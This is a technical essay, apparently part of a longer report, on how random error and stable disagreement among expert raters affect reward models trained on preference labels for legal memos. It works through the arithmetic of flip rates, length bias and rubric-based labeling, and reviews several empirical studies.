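In the simplest case, every pair of memos has one right answer, and memo A is the better one half the time. Each expert picks the worse memo with probability e, the flip rate, and makes mistakes independently of everyone else. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P = (1 − e)² + e²

Chance agreement is 0.5, because the labels divide evenly between A and B. The usual formula for kappa then gives:

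κ = (P − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1 − 4e + 4e² = (1 − 2e)²

A developer who has measured kappa can therefore work backwards to the flip rate, as long as experts are right more often than wrong:

e = (1 − √κ) / 2

For example, a kappa of 0.36 is within the range estimated earlier for legal experts. Its square root is 0.6, so the flip rate is 0.2. Each expert therefore picks the better memo 80% of the time, and two experts agree 68% of the time. The last two columns of the table below show the effects on a reward model, derived over the next few pages.

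| Kappa | Flip rate | Two experts agree | Best possible match to single labels | Labels needed, relative to error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.05 | 90.5% | 95% | 1.2 times |
| 0.64 | 0.10 | 82% | 90% | 1.6 times |
| 0.36 | 0.20 | 68% | 80% | 2.8 times |
| 0.16 | 0.30 | 58% | 70% | 6.3 times |
| 0.04 | 0.40 | 52% | 60% | 25 times |

The flip rate is lower than the rate at which experts disagree, and it's easy to confuse the two. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) calls a label noisy if it differs from the ground truth, such as a domain expert's choice, and cites a finding that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' labels are noisy. But if the people who supply the ground truth make mistakes as often as the crowd workers, those figures are disagreement rates, and the flip rate is about 11% to 25%.

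### Why a perfect reward model gets one label in five "wrong"

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it gives the higher score to the document that a rater chose. With a flip rate of 0.2, a reward model that always identifies the better memo will match only 80% of single labels, because the other 20% are mistakes. If the reward model's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy is:

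measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × a

At a flip rate of 0.2, a reward model that picks the better memo with probability a will agree with the test labels at a rate of 0.2 + 0.6a. A model that is right 90% of the time therefore scores 74%, and one that is right 85% of the time scores 71%. With 500 test labels, each score has a standard error of about two points, so a developer comparing scores only three points apart could easily ship the worse model.

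The formula also helps interpret scores that look poor. In this example, each expert is right 80% of the time, so she matches a colleague's labels 68% of the time. A reward model that also matches those labels 68% of the time is as accurate as she is.

Testing a reward model against a majority vote of experts raises the highest accuracy it can score. A perfect reward model would match the majority of three experts 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94% of the time.

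When labels flip at random with probability e below 0.5, a more accurate reward model still has a higher expected score on the noisy labels. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives this as the reason a learner can cope with random flips by choosing the candidate that fits the noisy data best. The result depends on the flips being unrelated to the documents. If an adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, a case the paper treats separately, even a fairly modest amount of corruption can lead the same procedure to a terrible choice. Experts aren't adversaries, but their mistakes can cluster in a similar way, for example if everyone overlooks the same kind of error.

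### How the score gap shrinks

So far every pair has had one right answer. The Bradley-Terry model also allows for close calls, so imagine that lawyers who never slipped would choose memo A 95% of the time. The score gap that fits this preference is 2.94. If each lawyer's label now has a 20% chance of being flipped, A wins when she prefers A and labels it correctly, or prefers B and slips:

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77

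The reward model learns a preference of 77%, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.21. The same calculation for other pairs shows that large gaps shrink most:

| Lawyers who would choose A without slips | True gap | Labels for A | Learned gap | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 | 59% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 | 56% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 | 48% |
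| 95% | 2.94 | 77% | 1.21 | 41% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 | 29% |

However bad memo B is, memo A can't win more than 80% of the labels, so the reward gap can't exceed 1.39. A memo that relies on a repealed statute, which careful lawyers would reject 99 times out of 100, loses only slightly more often than one they would reject 90 times out of 100. This makes the reward model less useful for steering a language model away from serious errors.

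Flipped labels also imply score gaps that don't add up. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats a third memo, C, 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that A beats C 90% of the time. With flips, the first two gaps are 0.62 each, which would put A ahead of C by 1.24, but labels comparing A with C directly imply a gap of 1.05. No three scores can match all three gaps, so the reward model can only fit them approximately.

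This shrinkage matters in the next stage of training, where a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives the standard result for the best language model under such a penalty, which implies that training multiplies the odds of writing A over B by e^(gap/β). Here e is now the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, the true gap of 2.94 would multiply the odds by 19, but the learned gap of 1.21 multiplies them by 3.3. The developer could compensate by lowering β to 0.41, but because small gaps have shrunk less, this would overstate the gap for the table's 60% preference by about 45%.

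Close calls also complicate the link between kappa and flip rate. If every pair were like the 95% example, the experts' kappa would be 0.29 and the formula would give a flip rate of 0.23, which is 0.03 too high. The excess comes from the 5% of careful lawyers who really do prefer B. Their preference lowers kappa just as a slip would.

### How many more labels does random error cost?

If each label is scored +1 for A and −1 for B, then for a pair where A is better, error-free labels average 1 and labels with a flip rate of 0.2 average 0.6. The reward model has to distinguish this weaker signal from everything else that varies between thousands of pairs. Random variation in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so matching the signal-to-noise ratio of error-free labels takes 1 / 0.6², or about 2.8, times as many labels. Since κ is also 0.6², or 0.36,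 at this flip rate, the multiplier is 1/κ.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a version of this for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They show that the error in the trained model is at most proportional to:

1 / (1 − 2e) × √(d / n)

Here e is the flip rate, d is the number of parameters and n is the number of labels. To keep this limit constant as the flip rate rises, n has to grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e)², or 1/κ. Chowdhury and colleagues say their approach extends to reward models, but the proof assumes a known flip rate, a training loss that corrects for it, and a model much simpler than a real neural network.

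A better algorithm can't fully remove the need for extra labels. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) includes a theorem in which the minimum number of examples needed to learn reliably from randomly flipped labels grows by the same factor of 1 / (1 − 2e)². The theorem concerns the hardest problems of a given complexity and holds even for a learner that can use quantum versions of the examples. The multiplier for a particular reward model could be higher or lower than 1/κ.

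If 10,000 error-free labels would be enough, a developer should budget for about 62,500 labels at a kappa of 0.16 (a flip rate of 0.3), or about 28,000 at a kappa of 0.36 (a flip rate of 0.2). Giving each lawyer twice as long per pair could therefore pay for itself if it reduced the flip rate from 0.3 to 0.2, because the developer would need less than half as many labels.

### When experts apply different standards

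None of this arithmetic holds if the mistakes aren't mistakes. Imagine a panel in which half the lawyers always want a firm recommendation and half always want every risk spelled out. They agree on 36% of the pairs. On the other 64%, each group unanimously chooses a different memo. Two lawyers picked at random agree 68% of the time and kappa is 0.36, the same as for the panel with a flip rate of 0.2. The resulting reward models would have little in common:

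| | Random error | Two equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Agreement between two random experts | 68% | 68% |
| Best possible match to single labels | 80% | 68% |
| Pairs with a winner to learn, given unlimited labels | All | 36% |

On the disputed pairs, half the labels favor A and half favor B, so the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward model scores A and B equally. Collecting a million labels instead of a thousand would only make that estimate more precise. The reward model learns the preferences the two groups share, but its scores don't indicate which answer is better where they disagree.

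For any large panel with a kappa of 0.36 and labels split evenly between A and B, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach against single labels is between 68% and 80%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across the pairs. A score well above 80% on such labels would suggest a problem with the test, such as training pairs leaking into it.

When the groups are unequal, the reward model learns the larger group's standard. If 60% of the lawyers want firmness, the reward gap on a disputed pair settles at 0.41 in favor of the firmer memo. At 75% the gap is 1.10, and at 90% it is 2.20. The size of the gap still reflects the disagreement among the lawyers, but the next stage of training can turn a slim majority into a near-certainty. With a gap of 0.41 and β at 1, a language model that started out equally likely to write either memo would write the firm one 60% of the time, matching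 the panel. With β at 0.05, the value OpenAI used in its largest summarization model, the same gap would produce odds of more than 3,000 to 1 in favor of the firm memo. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but it moves in that direction.

Taking a majority vote before training shifts the reward model in the same direction. If five lawyers from the 60:40 panel label each disputed pair and the developer keeps only the majority label, the firm memo wins 68% of the time and the gap rises from 0.41 to 0.77. If the lawyers' disagreement had come from random error, the same vote would have removed most of the mistakes.

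Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization*, describe structured disagreement between people as "functionally equivalent to noise" for an algorithm that is trying to learn one shared preference. This is true of the loss on any one pair, which depends only on the votes. But treating disagreement as noise presupposes a shared preference, which the panel doesn't have on the disputed pairs above. If the developer treated the smaller group as unreliable, the labels would be cleaner only because the developer had adopted the larger group's view of good advice.

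### Why length can end up dominating

When experts disagree about the qualities they care about most, those qualities cancel out, and a minor quality that everyone likes can take over.

Return to the equal panel, and suppose that all the lawyers also slightly prefer a longer memo. For the first group, a firmer recommendation adds 2 points to a memo's lead; for the second, it subtracts 2. Greater length adds 0.5 points for everyone. The lawyers choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts:

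| Pair | First group chooses A | Second group chooses A | All labels for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is longer and firmer | 92% | 18% | 55% |
| A is longer and less firm | 18% | 92% | 55% |

Firmness makes no difference to the pooled labels. The longer memo wins 55% of the time either way, so the best-fitting reward model gives no weight to firmness and adds 0.21 for length, even though every lawyer on the panel cares four times as much about firmness as about length. The 0.21 difference in reward is small, but at a β of 0.05 it could make the longer memo more than 70 times as likely as the shorter one.

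Random error makes this worse, because a hurried lawyer may miss an overruled case but will rarely misjudge which memo is longer. Her labels therefore correlate strongly with length but only weakly with accuracy.

Many reward models reward appearances. Liu and colleagues report results on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct reply when the writing style varies. An earlier reward model from their company, Skywork, was right 89% of the time when style favored the correct reply, 72% when the styles matched, and 42% when style favored the wrong reply. Their newer 8-billion-parameter model scored 97%, 95% and 87% on the same three comparisons. It was trained on far more data, so careful labeling may not explain all of the improvement, and the test can't show whether the earlier bias came from rater disagreement or from something else in the data.

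*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta screened out training pairs based on differences in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't rely on either. Even so, the share of replies with emojis jumped in versions 11 and 12. The reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Emojis can't be the whole explanation, because their use also jumped in version 11, which was one of the most successful releases. Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

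### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of random error by corrupting clean labels. Gao and colleagues did this in 2024 with two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in conversation. They trained a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They then had a smaller language model, with 770 million parameters, write pairs of answers, and they labeled each pair using the reward model's scores. They flipped between 5% and 50% of the labels and trained the small model on the result with DPO. They measured success by how often the reward model scored the trained model's answers above those of its starting version.

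Each 10-percentage-point increase in the flip rate reduced the win rate by less than 10 points when the flip rate was below 0.3, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 0.4. Training still helped at a flip rate of 0.45, where the win rate remained above 50%, but completely random labels made the language model worse than it was before training.

This pattern fits the theory well. Raising the flip rate from 0 to 0.2 increases the number of labels needed to 2.8 times the noise-free number, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.45 increases it from 25 to 100 times that number. With a fixed supply of labels, the win rate should therefore change little at first as noise increases, then drop sharply. The study's best-known figure, from its abstract, is that a 10-point increase in noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. This applies only when noise is already above 40%, which Cao, Xu and colleagues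 don't mention when they repeat the figure. For experts with a kappa of 0.36, the results imply a win rate less than 20 points below that achieved with perfect labels.

Gao and colleagues also varied how the errors were distributed. In one version, every label had the same chance of being flipped. In another, errors were more common on close pairs, as they probably are when people do the labeling. In a third, the researchers added random noise to the scores before choosing a winner. At the same overall error rate, all three did similar harm.

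The type of noise did matter when cleaning the data. Keeping only pairs with a clear enough difference in score, using a cutoff of 0.8 on the predicted preference, improved results for the second and third types of noise, even though it discarded over half the data. It did not help with uniform flips, which are as common among clear-cut pairs as among close ones. A developer would find this filtering harder to do, because it used the large reward model that served as the ground truth.

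All three types of noise are departures from a single standard. None of them represents disagreement between two groups of experts who want different things, so the experiment provides no evidence about that case.

### Training on labels that people really disagree about

Nie and colleagues tested whether disagreement among real raters makes a reward model worse. Three annotators read pairs of chat replies drawn from user traffic and judged which reply in each pair was more engaging. The researchers then built three training sets from the same labels. The first kept only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, the second kept every label, including contradictory ones, and the third kept one randomly chosen label per pair.

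They trained two kinds of reward model on each set. One scores each reply separately, as in ordinary RLHF, and the other reads both replies and picks the better one. The table shows how often each matched the annotators on held-out pairs:

| Training labels | Separate scores: single labels | Separate scores: unanimous pairs | Direct comparison: single labels | Direct comparison: unanimous pairs |
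|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| Every label, conflicts included | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

Training on any of the three sets improved the reward models' scores on the unanimous test pairs by about 4 to 6 points, and the differences between the sets were less than a point, so contradictory labels did almost no harm. If pairs were equally hard and annotators erred independently, the gap between the two kinds of test score would imply a flip rate of roughly 0.25 to 0.33, higher than in the running example. That estimate is probably too high, because unanimous pairs tend to be easier, but the labels were clearly noisy and the reward models still learned from them.

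The results also show the effect of the accuracy ceiling. Nie and colleagues say that the improvement hardly showed up on single-label tests. This is true for the models that score replies separately, which changed by −0.1 to +1.2 points. The direct-comparison models gained 1.5 to 2.4 points on the same labels, so the noise reduced the measured improvement but didn't hide it completely.

Keeping all three labels for each pair instead of one made no consistent difference to the reward models, although it tripled the number of labels and should have helped substantially by the 1/κ rule. Perhaps the models already had enough labels, or perhaps a second label on the same pair improves them less than a label on a new pair.

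Nie and colleagues warn that engagement is subjective, and that work requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. They applied a stricter rule when annotators judged whether a chat character should generate an image, keeping only the cases with high consensus. Legal memos require both subjective and factual judgments. Disagreement about a memo's tone might do little damage, but when annotators disagree about whether a notice period has expired, at least one of the labels is wrong.

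### Where more labels did not help

In theory, random error slows learning but never stops it. Two other projects found cases where extra training, or extra data, brought no benefit.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published dataset of crowd workers' choices between chatbot replies. Each model was trained on the same labels in a different order. For about 25% of the training pairs, the models' average score was higher for the reply the rater had rejected than for the one the rater had chosen, even though the models had been trained on those labels.

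Some of those labels look like plain mistakes. When a chatbot was asked how to study efficiently for a test, the rater preferred a reply that said only that it was a tough question to one that gave a paragraph of sensible advice. To check more systematically, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel a validation set, then sorted the pairs by score gap and split them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label 96% of the time in the group with the highest gaps, 54% in the group nearest zero and 16% in the group with the lowest gaps.

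They then trained new reward models on one-tenth of the data at a time. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and models trained on the next two did no better than chance. When the researchers reversed the labels in the lowest fifth, those pairs became about as useful as ordinary data.

This is good evidence that the lowest group conflicts with the rest of the data, but not that every label in it is a mistake. A minority of raters who consistently applied a different standard would produce the same results. The reward models would learn the majority's standard, score the minority's choices as wrong, and do better once those labels were reversed. The Thai bar examiner who gave low marks to three answers that omitted the decisive provision would probably land in the lowest group too. GPT-4's agreement with the majority wouldn't prove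 the minority wrong, since GPT-4 could share the majority's standard.

When Wang and colleagues trained a standard reward model on all the data, its accuracy on validation pairs peaked at around 4,500 steps and then declined, while its accuracy on the training data kept rising. A large neural network can memorize individual labels, including mistaken ones. The theory behind the 1/κ rule assumes a model too simple to do this. Memorization is a particular risk when each pair has only one label, because nothing else in the data contradicts a mistaken label for that pair.

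Their validation scores also illustrate the ceiling that noisy labels put on measured accuracy. The reward models matched roughly 70% of the original labels. Wang and colleagues put agreement among crowd workers at about 60% to 70%, and by the earlier formulas even a perfect reward model would then match only 72% to 82% of single labels. Accuracy was roughly 80% on the pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original label, although those pairs were probably also easier.

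Liu and colleagues found that extra preference data improved their reward model only after they curated it. Their Skywork-Reward-V2 project collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources, and they ran this test on an early version of the dataset with 16 million. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve their initial reward model. When they first checked labels against human-verified examples and other models' judgments, performance rose steadily as the dataset grew. About 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

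If the errors had been random, the reward model should have learned something from those 12 million pairs. The most likely explanation is that many of the errors were biased in the same direction. The researchers had set aside all the pairs with original human labels for an earlier stage, so most of the 12 million probably had labels from language models, which can share biases. The pairs may also have been too easy or repetitive to teach the reward model anything new. In either case, the test is better evidence about machine-made labels than about human disagreement.

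Human checking made the largest difference in the project's smaller experiments. Filtering a batch of pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering with human annotators raised it by 2.3 points. Reversing the labels that failed the checks also consistently improved scores, much as Wang and colleagues had found. In both studies, it is unclear whose labels were reversed.

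A study of open preference datasets gives similar but less direct evidence. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked four general-purpose collections with an independent reward model, which scored the chosen answer higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. They then built a new dataset from the best examples in five collections. It was 30% smaller than the most effective single dataset, yet language models trained on it with DPO did better on key benchmarks. The improvement can't be attributed to cleaner labels alone, because they also selected for well-written requests and useful kinds of task. The rate of disagreement also isn't a direct measure of label error, because at a flip rate of 0.2 a perfect reward model would disagree with 20% of the labels, and an imperfect one would disagree with more.

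### Do these results apply to professional experts?

None of these experiments trained a reward model on labels from practicing lawyers, physicians or other professionals judging long documents in their own field. Gao and colleagues simulated their raters, and Wang and colleagues used crowd workers' labels. Meta's annotators judged how engaging a chat reply was. Skywork's annotators could check facts with search engines and AI assistants, which is closer to professional practice, but the experiments covered general chatbot replies.

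The arithmetic for random error should apply to experts too, because it doesn't depend on who the raters are. If legal experts' kappa is between 0.3 and 0.5 and all their disagreement is random, their flip rate is about 0.15 to 0.23. Gao and colleagues found gradual losses in that range, and a developer would need roughly two to three times as many labels as with perfect raters.

The experiments are a less certain guide to the effects of noise in expert labels. Expert labels cost more, so a developer will usually have fewer of them, and a reward model can memorize a small dataset more easily. Gao and colleagues, by comparison, drew on collections of 93,000 and 161,000 training examples. Experts' choices may also be harder to generalize from. Even in Meta's case, a reward model that matched 73% of labels in the batch it had trained on matched only 57% in the next batch, collected about a month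 later. Much of that drop must come from changes in the conversations, since the raters were similar and the guidelines were largely unchanged. A reward model trained on lease memos could lose as much accuracy on employment contracts, even if the lawyers labeled both carefully.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns stable disagreement between groups of experts, such as litigators and in-house lawyers. A developer who knows who gave each label could test its effect by training one reward model on labels pooled from both groups and one on each group's labels alone, using the same number of labels for each model. The developer would then test every model on new choices from each group. If the pooled model predicted each group's choices as well as that group's own model did, the disagreement would be mostly random and more labels would help. If it did worse for both groups, they would be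 teaching it different preferences.

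## Do written rubrics give steadier labels than side-by-side comparison?

A developer who wants steadier labels could give lawyers a rubric, a written list of criteria with points attached, instead of asking them which memo is better. For memos about the tenant who wants to leave her lease, the rubric might award two points for finding the break clause, two for the correct notice date, one for anticipating the landlord's response and one for a clear recommendation. The lawyer scores each memo separately, and the one with more points becomes the preferred memo.

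A rubric gives the lawyer less to decide at once. In Legal Research Bench, for example, attorneys agreed on 83.4% of individual criteria. The scores also show why a memo won, and an LLM judge can apply the same list to thousands of new memos. But some of the extra agreement comes from fixing the criteria's weights in advance. If the earlier litigator and in-house lawyer both had to use the litigator's weights, their totals would be more similar, but the in-house lawyer's view of good advice would no longer affect the labels.

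A comparison lets each lawyer weigh the whole memo, including qualities she can't put into words. The psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927 that people distinguish between two things more reliably than they score one thing alone. On a rubric, two memos can tie at five points each even though every lawyer would choose the same one. But a comparison doesn't record the lawyer's reasons, so if she is hurried and picks the longer memo for its length, nobody will know. A rubric at least tells her to look for the break clause, although her general impression of the memo may still affect her scores.

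### Testing both methods on the same legal tasks

For JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues had practicing lawyers use both methods. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey built to represent work at large US law firms. Fourteen were litigation tasks, such as outlining a reply brief, and 16 were transactional, such as drafting a closing checklist. Each task had its own expert-written rubric of 2 to 26 criteria, including deductions for faults such as invented facts.

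To test the methods, the researchers needed to know in advance which outputs were supposed to be better. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write all of them, instructing it to make each "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. It wrote 50 versions at each level for each task. An attorney with more than 30 years' experience had judged that this kind of variation resembled that in junior lawyers' work.

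Fifty-one lawyers took part, with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level. She either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, and switched methods for the next task. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons:

| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments favoring the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
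| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 when the three levels come out in the intended order and −1 when they come out reversed. It makes the gap between the methods look very large because pooling judgments magnifies small differences. On average, 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently favors the higher level 66.9% of the time, the rate for comparisons, a majority of 17 will favor it 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the rate for rubrics, the majority will favor it 64% of the time. The pooled results were close to this, with 91% of pairs in the intended order for comparisons and 57% for rubrics. A developer who collects one label per pair would see only the 12.7-percentage-point difference between individual judgments (95% confidence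 interval 6.7 to 18.6).

The lawyers spent about 242 hours on the work. Yang and colleagues value that time at $48,500, though some of the lawyers worked for free. The estimate uses $1,000 an hour for lawyers at two large firms and $125 for those recruited through the data company Snorkel AI. At the lower rate, the median comparison would cost $4 and the median rubric score about $10.

### Length explains much of the advantage

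The longer output was also the higher-level one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a lawyer who always chose the longer text would have matched the intended order almost every time.

To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to make 300 more comparisons. The researchers kept each "excellent" output but replaced its rival with a new, longer one written at the same lower level. If the original outputs had 1,000 and 500 words, the new rival had about 1,500. The lawyers had chosen the excellent output in 70.3% of the original comparisons, but they chose it in only 43.7% when the rival was longer.

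Suppose being longer helps the excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, then:

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

This gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q, so length accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage above chance. Without the length effect, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent output about 57% of the time. The confidence interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, which includes the rubrics' 4.2 points above chance (54.2%). Length may also have helped the rubric scores, but the researchers didn't repeat the test for them.

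The 66% can reflect reasonable preferences as well as bias, because a memo with three times as many words may cover more of the client's risks. But the time spent suggests that many lawyers skimmed. The study's figures on length imply that the three outputs for a task typically totaled roughly 4,500 words, and three comparisons at the median pace took less than six minutes. Reading all three outputs in that time would require a pace of more than 750 words a minute, and few people can read a legal document closely that fast.

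The most experienced lawyers' choices also give some reason to doubt the intended order. Lawyers with up to seven years' experience favored the higher level in about 74% of comparisons, but those with 20 years or more favored it in only 56%. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could be due to chance. But they may also have been less impressed by length, or wanted something that the six qualities left out.

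### Did the rubrics get a fair test?

The study tested only one set of rubrics, and its criteria rarely separated the three levels. Yang and colleagues compared scores on individual criteria and found that about three-quarters were ties. In the remaining quarter, the higher-level output did only slightly better. For example, excellent outputs earned more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. The researchers also examined five of the rubrics and found that 80% of the items related to the six qualities, mostly to completeness. A rubric with more criteria for precision or nuance might have separated the levels better.

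Small choices in the scoring rules can also change the result. GPT-5.4, used as an LLM judge, gave excellent outputs more points for good content than it gave intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4 on average). But it also deducted more for faults (3.0 against 1.9), which cancelled out the difference. Without the deductions, its average score was higher for excellent outputs than for intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

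The constructed levels were also simpler than real differences between memos, because all six qualities rose and fell together. Experts disagree most when one memo is more thorough and the other is clearer. The researchers also tested mixed outputs, and comparisons kept a similar advantage (58% against 45%), but GPT-5.4 judged these instead of lawyers.

The study also doesn't establish which method gives steadier labels. In 66.2% of comparisons, a lawyer favored the same quality level as the majority of her colleagues. That is higher than the 55.3% agreement between two individual lawyers because a majority averages out some of the noise. The lawyers were also generally reading different versions of the outputs. If every lawyer independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, two of them would agree 55.7% of the time. We can therefore learn little from the agreement figures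 beyond the lawyers' general lean toward the higher level.

Measuring how steady the labels are requires several lawyers to judge the same texts with each method. Several lawyers scored each of 206 outputs with the rubrics, and their agreement was moderate (a coefficient of 0.442). But several lawyers judged the same side-by-side comparison in only three cases, which is too few to compare the methods fairly.

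### Training with rubric scores

JudgmentBench tests how well lawyers' judgments match an intended order, but Yang and colleagues did not train a reward model on either kind of label. They cite earlier studies in which training with rubrics worked well. In one, rubric-based training worked better than preference-trained reward models for teaching language models to follow instructions. In another, on medicine and science, rubric rewards worked better than a single overall score for each answer from an LLM judge.

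*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes training a language model to write better research plans without paying experts to grade each attempt. A second model read published papers and extracted a research goal from each, along with a rubric of ten features that a good plan should have. The model in training received only the goal. A frozen copy of its starting version graded each plan with the rubric, and the share of criteria satisfied became part of the reward. A plan earned credit for a criterion only if the relevant passage also met seven general guidelines, such as giving a specific solution and having no overlooked flaws.

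Machine learning experts then spent 225 hours checking the results. They preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals, and approved 84% of the rubric items. This is good evidence that rubric rewards can improve open-ended work. It doesn't show that they beat rewards based on comparisons, because the experts didn't evaluate a model trained that way. The experts also judged the plans by comparing them side by side.

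Rubrics didn't remove the length problem either. In early experiments, the plans grew much longer, since a longer plan has more chances to satisfy a criterion. Goel and colleagues had to strictly limit the length of the final plan.

Goel and colleagues' method would be harder to apply to legal advice. A published machine learning paper describes an approach that researchers carried out and reviewers accepted, so it is a reasonable source of criteria. Legal work has no obvious equivalent, because neither a winning brief nor a senior lawyer's memo settles what good advice is. The research goals also included their constraints, whereas a tenant's question may omit most of what her lawyer needs to know. Goel and colleagues extended the method to medical research, where plans also improved, but a panel of language models graded those plans, not physicians.

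Even a narrow criterion leaves room for judgment. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLM judges on 624 claims with citations. The judges rated whether each source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Their agreement with human-reviewed labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.32 to 0.64 for relevance and from 0.58 to 0.70 for support. Many disputes about relevance arose because the criterion didn't cover sources that were on topic but contradicted the claim. The gap in the Thai bar examination's grading rules caused a similar problem.

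Leung and colleagues also found that LLM judges with similar overall accuracy could differ a lot in leniency. A more lenient judge accepts more bad citations but rejects fewer good ones. A language model trained on a judge's scores would learn from whichever mistake that judge makes more often.

### Turning grades into preference pairs

Developers can combine the two methods by grading outputs against criteria, then using the grades to decide which output in a pair is better. Two teams have done this for law, and both named the result LegalRewardBench.

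Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They gave four language models each question with a set of legal passages. Half the sets included the passage that answered the question, and half didn't. An LLM judge then graded each of the 2,400 responses on up to four points, in a fixed order of priority:

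1. whether the model attempted an answer
2. whether the passages supported its answer
3. whether the answer was correct
4. whether it was complete

The first point on which two responses differed decided the winner. If one response made an unsupported claim and the other was well supported but incomplete, the supported one won, however serious the omission. When the passages couldn't answer the question, only the first point counted, and declining to answer was better. The researchers discarded ties, which left 1,220 of the 3,600 pairs.

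They then rebuilt the pairs using grades from other LLM judges. Only 15 pairs (1.2%) reversed, 91.7% kept the same winner, and the remaining 7% apparently became ties. Most of this stability came from 957 pairs that depended only on whether a model had attempted an answer, which is easy to see. The LLM judges' Fleiss' kappa on that point was 0.998, and 99.8% of those pairs kept their winner. By subtraction, only about 62% of the other 263 pairs did. These pairs depended on support, correctness or completeness, which require the kind of judgment that lawyers disagree on when they assess a memo.

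Most of the unstable pairs became ties rather than reversals, so changing the LLM judge mainly changed which pairs entered the dataset. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among LLM judges can't replace checks by legal experts, and they leave those checks to future work.

Length was also a problem here. Refusals averaged about 11 tokens and the answers paired with them about 100, so a model could learn to favor one length over the other. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the original legal pairs, its accuracy rose only from 59.3% to 61.9%. After they rewrote responses to balance the lengths, its accuracy reached 81.8%. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the format, because the test pairs appear to have been rewritten in the same way.

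*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used more human labor. Its dataset covers Chinese law, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each question based on a reference answer. Software scored a few tasks by fixed rules, such as deducting one point for each month of error in a predicted prison term, and an LLM judge scored the rest with the rubrics. The researchers then paired responses whose scores were at least 10% apart and kept the 1,331 pairs in which an annotator also preferred the higher-scoring response.

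These checks weren't fully independent, because annotators on long drafting tasks could read the LLM judge's reasons for its scores before choosing. This may help explain why annotators agreed most often on those tasks, at 96%, although the sample was small and the drafts may have differed more in quality.

Huang and colleagues also trained legal reward models on about 39,000 other pairs, which GPT-5.2 had graded against reference answers. A standard reward model built on Qwen3-8B matched 73.0% of the dataset's labels, while the untrained Qwen3-8B matched 75.7% when asked to compare the responses. Training raised the accuracy of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 65.8% to 72.6%. Training on graded pairs can apparently improve a weaker model, but it didn't reliably produce a better judge of legal work.

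### What happens when developers discard contested pairs?

Keeping only pairs where a person and an automatic score agree removes many mistakes. It also removes cases where competent lawyers would disagree, which alone raises the agreement figure.

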